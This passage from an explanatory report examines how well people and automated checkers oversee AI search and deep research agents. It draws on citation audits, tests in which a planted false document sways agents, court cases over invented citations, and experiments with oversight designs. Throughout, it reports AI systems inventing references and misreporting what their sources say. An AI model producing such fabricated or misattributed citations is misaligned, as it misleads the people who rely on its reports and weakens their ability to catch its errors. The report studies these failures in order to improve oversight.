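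The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. They did not mention another 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Overviews averaged 13 claims, of which between one and two were unsupported. The cited pages supported every claim in only 41.9% of overviews.

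The 11% is best read as an upper limit. The researchers could not read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If these supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the other faults were claims about weather forecasts and school closures that had changed before the researchers saved the page. The language model's misjudgments are a smaller worry, since human checkers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

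Google's choice of sources looked better than its use of them. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the domains cited in its overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page. Half of those ordinary results led to sites such as Facebook and YouTube, where anyone can post, compared with 14% of the citations. But people mostly click near the top of the page, and the top result averaged 0.78, slightly better than the 0.74 for citations on the same searches. The overviews' sources were therefore no more credible, on average, than the link a typical user would open.

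Of the cited domains, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. These domains were slightly more credible than the other citations, so their absence makes Google's selection harder to follow but is not a sign of poor sources. Xu and colleagues also found that claims were little more faithful to their sources when those sources were credible, so recognizing a respected publisher does not replace opening the page to check the claim.

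### A second audit with harder questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found far more faults when they asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. An AI classifier judged that only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check were supported. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

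On the corrected estimate, about 43% of the checkable statements lacked support, roughly four times the rate in the earlier audit. The earlier rate was even lower for health overviews, with about 5% of claims unsupported. Google's summaries are unlikely to have become that much worse in five months, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The newer audit used long questions, averaging 44 words, from a set OpenAI published for testing AI on realistic health conversations. It also judged whole statements, so one unsupported detail could make a statement fail, whereas Xu and colleagues judged each fact separately.

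The audits also seem to have counted support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues apparently looked only at the pages attached to the statement. The stricter test is closer to the experience of a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence, while the looser one suits a reader willing to search all eight or so sources.

Agnoli and colleagues then had another AI model grade the overviews against criteria physicians wrote for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them. The researchers suggest that Google's model may write partly from what it learned in training and find matching links afterwards. Errors by the two AI judges could have hidden a weak relationship between citation support and accuracy. Still, a reader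 who confirms an overview's citations may learn little about whether the answer as a whole is right.

Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for omissions rather than false statements. The physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of overviews recommended care with suitable urgency. Google's overviews were therefore much better at some medical tasks than their overall score of 38.2% suggests, but a reader would need medical knowledge to notice most of what was missing.

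Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages were of higher quality than ordinary results, but not when compared with only the top five. Agnoli and colleagues compared the citations only with the top five results and found that the cited pages were of slightly lower quality.

### Statements and links in deep research reports

Early audits of AI search often looked for invented or misattributed sources. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. A Google search for any of the excerpts would have returned the original article among the first three results. The tools often guessed instead of responding that they could not answer, and several invented links. The companies have since replaced many of the models tested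 in March 2025.

Deep research reports are longer and need a more detailed check. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split each report into statements and set aside remarks that did not help answer the question. It then filled in two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources a statement cites, and the other which sources support it. The table combines the two grids for a made-up report with three statements and three sources.

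| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Cited and supports it | Neither | Neither |
| Statement 2 | Cited but does not support it | Supports it but not cited | Neither |
| Statement 3 | Cited but does not support it | Neither | Neither |

Only one of the three citations is accurate. Statement 3 is unsupported because none of the listed sources backs it. Source B supports statement 2, but the report cites source A, which does not. Sources B and C are unused links because the report lists them but never cites them.

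The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems, including five deep research agents. These are the agents' results from August 2025.

| Agent | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements with no support | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 55% | 13% | 0% |
| Google (Gemini) | 80% | 54% | 15% |
| You.com | 63% | 75% | 66% |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 95% | 90% | 33% |
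| Perplexity | 63% | 98% | 58% |

Sources that are listed but never cited can make a report look better researched than it is. You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources but cited only about a third of them. OpenAI's reports listed 18 sources and had far fewer unsupported statements, but a user who judged reports by the length of the source list would have trusted You.com's more.

An answer counted as one-sided if it lacked either arguments for the view in the question or arguments against it. Many of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that gave only the reasons requested was arguably answering the question, but a reader who had asked it sincerely would have received only sources that supported her view.

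The rates of unsupported statements need more caution. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62). The agent that did best was made by OpenAI, which also made GPT-5. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its other results. Its reports contained about six citations each, and 58% of its citations were accurate, yet only one relevant statement in 40 had any support. This is possible only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The audit is stronger evidence that the agents differed widely than of any one agent's fault rate.

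Human readers have also found many misreported sources. *Deep Research Agents*, a review by Wong, Ong and colleagues of these agents in medicine, describes a study by Keplinger and colleagues in which five agents wrote a literature review on dermatology. For the agents from Google and Perplexity, 47% to 50% of references had fake authors or titles. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle error or misrepresentation. Wong and colleagues note that subtle errors are hard to detect without thorough checking by an expert. A quick check of the references from OpenAI's agent would therefore have missed most of its faults.

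### Faithful reports of false sources

A report can also describe its sources accurately and still be wrong because one of them is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a single misleading document affects a deep research agent's reports. An average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when the document was present, compared with none when it was absent. These figures exclude reports that only mentioned the conclusion or rejected it.

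Five AI models with web search, including the three behind the open-source agents, had classified every document in the collection as misleading when asked to check it. The models were evidently better at judging a document when that was their whole task than when they were collecting material for a report.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a separate benchmark of 100 questions, produced a similar result. One plausible false document reduced the accuracy of otherwise strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. The agents had often found the true records too, but deferred to the false document, which stated an answer directly.

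Both experiments ensured that a false document was available, so they show how agents respond to false documents but not how often agents encounter them on the web. An audit that compares claims with cited pages would count such a citation as sound, because the link works and the page supports the claim. An overseer would catch the error only by questioning the document itself or comparing it with other evidence.

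### Professionals who missed invented sources

The best-known professional failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited court decisions that it had invented, and a colleague signed the filing without looking them up. Both had a duty to check that the cases existed. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. The passenger's lawyers stood by the cases even after the other side questioned them. In June 2023, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the two lawyers had shown bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

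eDiscovery Today (2025) describes a similar ruling from eight days before the famous *Mata* decision, involving invented cases filed by a person who had no lawyer. *Mata* is an imperfect example of AI search because the ChatGPT of early 2023 did not normally search the web. But legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to research by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

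A 2026 case from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, is closer to AI search. In April, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child and wrote down her reasons. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that her record cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The error was discovered in October, after the CPS disclosed the record to the child's lawyers, who were challenging the prosecution.

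The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI answer to a web search, a claim that EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) keeps separate from what the court recorded. According to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, the CPS said its policy already required people to review AI output. Neither this policy nor the second official's approval prevented the error. The Chief Crown Prosecutor may have reviewed the reasoning without looking up the cited decision, since people often assume that a colleague has already done so.

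In 2025, Deloitte delivered a review of a welfare compliance system to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it. Some of the review's references were to works that did not exist, though both the firm and the department had a chance to check them. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed because he knew the field and had never heard of a book that the review attributed to a colleague. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI tool, and it repaid part of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unchanged.

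In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported invented references in papers accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The authors were responsible for the references, and several expert reviewers had read each paper. Reviewers mainly judge the research and rarely look up every reference, so missing the invented ones is weak evidence that they would miss an error in the experiments. NeurIPS noted that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper.

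In each of these cases, someone outside the original chain of review exposed the fault. The opposing lawyers wanted to win, Rudge knew the literature and GPTZero had a product to promote, so each had a reason to look up a source that the people responsible had taken on trust.

### The count of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of court decisions about content invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doubts that the problem is major.

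Part of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. Vaquill reports that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases on the November list dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been earlier decisions. A separate Canadian count was still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) gives 104 decisions about misuse of AI for all of 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026.

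Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so they are not failures of professional oversight. Among the 1,492 American cases on Charlotin's list in October, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. In Canada, 83% of the decisions involved people without lawyers. People representing themselves are also supposed to check their sources, but they may not know how to look up a judgment or that an AI system might invent one.

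British figures are less certain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries, but some involve suspected or disputed uses of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The true number is probably higher, since many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

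### What the cases leave out

Charlotin states that his list does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from his count without the total number of AI-assisted filings. The 587 cases would be about 0.6% of the total if American lawyers had submitted 100,000 such filings, but about 0.006% if they had submitted ten million. Both figures would also leave out fake citations that nobody noticed.

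A lawyer who looks up an AI system's citations, finds that one is invented and deletes it has overseen the search successfully, but no court will write about it. Reported failures would therefore look much the same whether one lawyer in ten checked citations or 99 in 100 did. Case reports can prove that an invented source can get past several trained people, but not that it usually does.

The record also over-represents the faults that are easiest to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. An opponent can show in minutes that a case does not exist, but to show that a filing misdescribes a real case, she has to read and interpret the judgment, and the other side may dispute her reading.

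Suppose AI-assisted filings contain 100 invented cases and 500 misdescribed ones. If opponents and judges expose 80% of the invented cases but only 10% of the misdescribed ones, the known errors will consist of 80 invented cases and 50 misdescribed ones. Invented cases would then make up 62% of known errors but only 17% of all errors. These detection rates are made up, but Keplinger and colleagues' findings on OpenAI's agent suggest that misreported sources can greatly outnumber invented ones.

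This bias also makes the recent decline harder to interpret. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond invented material. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of known incidents will fall faster than the number of errors. Lawyers may also have learned to check that a case exists without reading it closely enough to see whether it supports their argument.

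These counts cover invented content, so they leave out nearly all real precedents that an AI search failed to find. Even if an opponent cited a missing case, the judge would treat the omission as an ordinary gap in the argument and have no reason to ask whether an AI system had caused it.

Courts are also unusually good at exposing errors because each side has a motive to attack the other's sources, the sources are public, and a judge can demand copies. A market report or an internal memo seldom has a reader with both the motive and the means to check it. The CPS record went unchallenged for more than five months, until an opponent received a copy.

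## Tests of ways to improve oversight

Few AI reports are checked by an opponent, as court filings are, so designers have tried to help readers catch faults themselves. Some tools let users correct the search before or while it runs, and others make the finished report easier to check. Several of these tools have been tested only for whether people like them, which is much easier to find out than whether they help people catch more faults.

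### Plans and instructions before the search

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent has acted on it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for people and agents working together, the agent starts work only after the user has accepted its plan, which she can edit first. Reviewing the plan takes a minute or two, but it helps only if she notices what is wrong.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested how well people notice such errors in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. A control group only had to click "Proceed" after reading. Other participants first had to answer a prompt about what the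 AI had assumed in choosing a step, a prompt about what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, or both.

No prompt significantly reduced overreliance compared with the control group. People asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was significant only against people given the "what if" prompt. Participants considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, although the people who used it accepted the most faulty outputs. The prompts did not significantly increase the mental effort people reported.

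A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions prompt lowered the odds of a correct judgment by 55% compared with no prompt. It also found that people did better on tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results showed them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case the prompt helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the prompt helps or hurts. It also cannot show whether approving a plan is better than never seeing one, because everyone saw the plan.

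A user can also state her needs at the start and leave the agent alone. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents use that information. The researchers gave agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user. For example, a man and a woman with otherwise identical backgrounds each asked for a backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia. Language models then judged whether the agents' search queries and final recommendations reflected the difference. A score of 1 means that every pair differed in the expected direction, and 0 means no difference on average.

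The final recommendations scored 0.83, while the search requests scored only 0.15. In an exploratory part of the study, the agents investigated the same broad subproblem for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons. When the researchers gave agents two such facts about a user at once, none of the 266 search requests reflected both facts, but both appeared in 25 of the 29 reports that the judges could classify. A report tailored to the user is therefore poor evidence that the agent tailored its search. For example, a user who mentions a small budget may get low-cost recommendations even if the agent read much the same material as it would for anyone else.

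However, the two scores are not on a common scale, and a short query has little room to mention the user. The judges also failed to classify more than a third of the report pairs. If none of those pairs differed, the score for reports would fall from 0.83 to about 0.5, still well above the score for requests. All the tasks were in Chinese. The human check of the judges' labels is limited, because the paper extrapolates proportions from an audit of 13 items to a set of 312.

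Liu and colleagues varied facts about the user but did not vary criteria for sources. An instruction to prefer regulators' surveys is about the search itself, so it might affect the requests more. Researchers could test this by running the same question with and without the instruction and counting the regulators' surveys in each report. The user would need to write only one sentence, but she would have to know already that such surveys are better.

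### Control while the search runs

Pan and colleagues built InterDeepResearch to address complaints they had heard from users of deep research agents. It draws the search as a graph that links each query, page and note to the material it depends on. Users can stop the agent at any point, type a correction or quote an earlier page to it. If they select a sentence and press "Trace", another AI agent works backwards through the graph to find the evidence for that sentence.

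In the researchers' example, a headhunter looking for the founders of certain start-ups notices that many pages fail to load. She checks the original list, finds that the agent has invented company names, and tells it to keep to the list. The example shows that the controls make this possible, but not how often real users would catch and correct such errors.

In the test, 15 frequent users of deep research agents tried the system and rated it on a five-point scale, giving it an average of 4.8 for making the process visible, 4.4 for letting them steer and 4.5 for their satisfaction with the results. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not plant faults or count corrections. One participant had come to trust the agent while working with it and was "quite confident" that the report was truthful. That confidence may have been justified, but the programmers in Dissanayake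 and colleagues' experiment were also confident when silent errors remained.

One participant's experience suggests that tracing can improve recall. While collecting job advertisements, he traced one to a small forum about studying abroad that he would never have thought of, and found more useful information there. This control requires the user's attention while the search runs, and some participants complained about how long a trace took.

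*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) gives the user even more control. The agent keeps its plan in a document that the user can edit during the run, and the user can also pause the search, reject results and resume. Yang and Weng tested the agent without human involvement on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools. It answered about 70% correctly, compared with 67% for OpenAI's agent. This suggests that adding controls need not make an agent worse when it works alone, but the test did not measure whether people use the controls well.

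Yang and Weng acknowledge that they have not measured the benefit of intervention. They also warn that continuous monitoring is demanding and that users need expertise to spot subtle errors. A typical run lasts about 20 minutes, which the user could spend on something else.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for everyday tasks, compared four groups of users, who could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. A better test could use the same four groups for AI search. Researchers would plant faults in some of the searches, then count how many faults each group corrected and how many sound searches it spoiled.

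### Prompts to think before accepting

Some designs, which psychologists call "cognitive forcing functions", make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The table combines the results for the three forcing designs.

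| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient for about 67% of those meals with a forcing design and 72% without one. This small gap could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing designs would raise overall accuracy only when an AI is wrong more than about one time in five, and many search agents may be wrong less often than that on simple facts.

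With or without a forcing design, people also did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%. Human involvement in this task was therefore not meaningful by the standard that it should correct more errors than it introduces. But the participants were paid amateurs whose choices did not affect them, and experts might have rejected fewer correct suggestions.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that relies on satisfaction surveys might remove the designs that work. The benefit was clearer for people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with a forcing design, compared with 2% without one. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that chance could explain.

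Later research also gives little support for forcing designs as a general cure. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit from them for AI plans, and *Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which they may have worsened automation bias. Frequent prompts could also produce the approval fatigue found among programmers.

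Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor their judgment. This seems particularly well suited to AI search. Before opening a report, a user could write down three sources she would expect a good one to include. She would then notice if one was missing, whereas without her own list, the report's 40 sources might look complete. This takes a few minutes and requires some knowledge of the subject.

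### Marked doubts and quoted passages

A report can also direct the reader's attention by marking the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose four of 40 citations are unsound, and the agent marks eight citations as doubtful, including three of the unsound ones. A reader who opens the eight marked citations could catch three unsound ones, whereas eight chosen at random would include fewer than one on average.

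Marks showing where an AI is unsure have been less impressive in tests than the arithmetic suggests. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and these participants did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring doubtful passages reduced trust in the answer, but participants did not judge individual claims. Marks take the reader very little effort. Their value depends on whether they match the agent's errors, but an agent may not mark a claim based on a page it misread, and it cannot mark a source it never found.

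Quoting the relevant passage beside each claim reduces the cost of checking it. In the earlier example of a $200 error that a check catches half the time, an $8 check is worthwhile only if more than 8% of reports contain such an error. If a quotation cuts the cost to $2, the threshold falls to 2%. Complaints about existing agents suggest that this cost matters. One of the users Pan and colleagues interviewed called it "very cumbersome" to find a source and then the evidence within it. Participants later gave the trace feature, which finds both for them, an average rating of 4.3 out of five, but nobody measured whether they caught more misreported sources.

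A quotation of Statcounter's current number would have shown that the agent's figure of 69% for Japan was wrong. Readers still would not have learned that web traffic overstates the iPhone's share unless the agent had quoted that too. They might also treat a quotation as proof, stop opening the source pages, and miss a qualification in the next paragraph. An experiment would therefore have to include accurate quotations that mislead out of context, as well as cases where the agent misread its source.

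### Practice with a machine's failures

Training can change how people check an automated system's output. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others were only warned that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

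The researchers measured checking directly, which is better evidence than a satisfaction score. But people can check more without catching more errors, as the programmers who reran useless tests did. The benefit may also fade, just as those programmers seemed to become less cautious after a single success. An employer would have to repeat the training and keep preparing realistic failures for it.

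Planting known errors in ordinary work would give reviewers practice and measure how many errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or retrain. Suppose a firm plants 20 misreported figures over several months and a reviewer catches 12. Her estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The firm could also delete an important study from a finished report and see whether she asks for it.

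Planted errors take time to prepare, and somebody has to remove the ones the reviewer misses before the report goes out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors and neglect other kinds. The test also needs to include sound reports, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 planted errors.

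### Machines that check citations

A program can open every citation, which few people will do, and ask a language model whether the page supports the claim. The audits of AI search used this method. In Xu and colleagues' audit, people almost always agreed with the model's judgments, so the method can work well on short factual claims.

Suppose a firm's reports contain 1,000 citations, 100 of them unsound. A checker flags 80 of the unsound ones and wrongly flags 45 sound ones. A person then only has to open 125 citations instead of 1,000, and 20 of the 875 that passed (2.3%) are unsound, compared with 10% of the original set.

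Suppose instead that the checker shares many of the searcher's weaknesses and flags only 40 of the unsound citations. The person now has only 85 flagged citations to open, so the reports look better than before. But 60 of the 915 citations that passed (6.6%) are unsound. A low number of flags can therefore mean either that the searcher is good or that the checker is poor.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, gives an example of this weakness. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent based on GPT-4, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. The survey contrasts such cases with mathematics, where a proof assistant (a program that checks each step by fixed rules) can reject an error however convincing it seems to a language model.

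Citations have only a partial equivalent. An ordinary text search can prove that a quoted passage appears on the cited page, without the mistakes a language model might make. But deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgment. An AI checker from another company might make different mistakes, though it may have been trained on much of the same text. The firm can estimate how many unsound citations the checker passes by having people review a random sample of those it passed. If five of 200 are unsound, about 2.5% of all passed citations probably are.

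Even a perfect checker would approve a faithful summary of a false document and would have nothing to check where the agent had missed a source.

### Sampling what a search discarded

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over. Software divides the files into those to keep and those to discard, and reviewers then read a random sample of the discarded ones to estimate what the search missed.

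Suppose the search has found 4,500 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the discarded documents and find that five are relevant, or 0.5%. If the same share holds for the whole discard pile, it contains about 500 relevant documents, so

estimated recall = 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 500) = 90%

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000. The 95% range for the true share runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the discard pile could contain about 160 to 1,160 relevant documents. Recall could then be as high as about 97% (4,500 of 4,660) or as low as about 79% (4,500 of 5,660). A side that had promised to find at least 85% of the relevant documents could not yet be confident that it had done so.

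A larger sample narrows the range. If reviewers read 4,000 discarded documents and found 20 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 90%, but the range would shrink to about 85% to 94%. At one minute per document, the review would take 67 hours instead of 17.

The share of relevant documents in the discard pile can be misleading on its own. If the search had found only 500 relevant documents, the same sample would put recall at 50%, although 99.5% of the discarded documents would still be irrelevant. The estimate also depends on the reviewers. If they recognized only half of the relevant documents in the sample, the pile would contain about 1,000 relevant documents, and recall would be 82%. The method also treats all relevant documents as equally important, so the missing 500 could include one that decides the case.

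This method suits AI search in a closed collection, such as a company's archive or a fixed set of medical papers. The open web has no discard pile to sample, because an agent never sees most of the pages it doesn't use, nobody has a complete list of them, and pages change while the search runs. Relevant pages are also far too rare for random sampling to find. If an index contained ten billion pages and 50 of them were relevant, only about one in 200,000 random samples of 1,000 pages would include a relevant page. Even in their much smaller collection, Blair and Maron had to sample near misses.

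A user could still sample the pages that the agent's searches returned. Suppose they returned 600 pages, of which the agent opened 60 and found 24 relevant. A person reads 100 of the 540 unopened pages and finds three relevant. This suggests that the agent missed about 16 relevant pages and found about 60% of the relevant pages its search engine returned. If the engine never returned the regulator's survey, this estimate would not count it as missed, so recall for the whole web could be much lower. Capture-recapture with a truly independent search is a better way to estimate how many relevant pages the engine never returned, though only a rough one.

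Sampling the unopened pages also requires a record of every result the search engine returned, which ordinary users do not normally get. Research systems often lack good records too. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 systems they examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Saving the list of results would cost a company little and let a customer's staff do the sampling.

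### Rules that require a human check

Users and companies may not adopt any of these remedies voluntarily, since most of them take time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output.

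Most AI search falls outside this rule. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products. It includes tools intended to help judges research facts and law, but not a market analyst's use of a general research agent. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the rule's duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

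Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because Skitka's students still followed many wrong recommendations after learning about commission errors. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely cover whether they realistically can.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a more serious objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring a human check can make matters worse. The requirement reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty system it could not otherwise have justified. When the system does harm, the agency and the seller can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. The Crown Prosecution Service's human review policy, which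 did not keep a nonexistent case out of its records, resembles his description.

Defenders of these rules can reply that somebody has to be responsible. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* could penalize the lawyers because they had a clear duty to check their citations, whatever software they had used. Without such a duty, everyone involved could blame the machine. This is a good argument when the responsible person could have found the error, as the lawyers could have by looking up the cases. It is much weaker when the search missed a source that the responsible person had no practical way to discover, because blaming her would be unfair and would not improve the search.

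Another reply is that the law can require oversight that works, by demanding test results instead of a signature. Green largely agrees, since he proposes requiring agencies to show evidence for any form of human oversight before they rely on it. His objection is therefore strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which leaves room for regulators and standards bodies to insist on tests, but the word alone does not specify how many errors a company's overseers must catch.

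For AI search, such a test could use planted faults. A company would give its reviewers a mix of sound reports, reports with misread figures, and reports from which it had removed an important source. It would then publish how many faults the reviewers corrected, how many sound reports they made worse, and how long they took. If they caught most of the misread figures but almost none of the missing sources, the company could claim human oversight of its citations but not of its searches.
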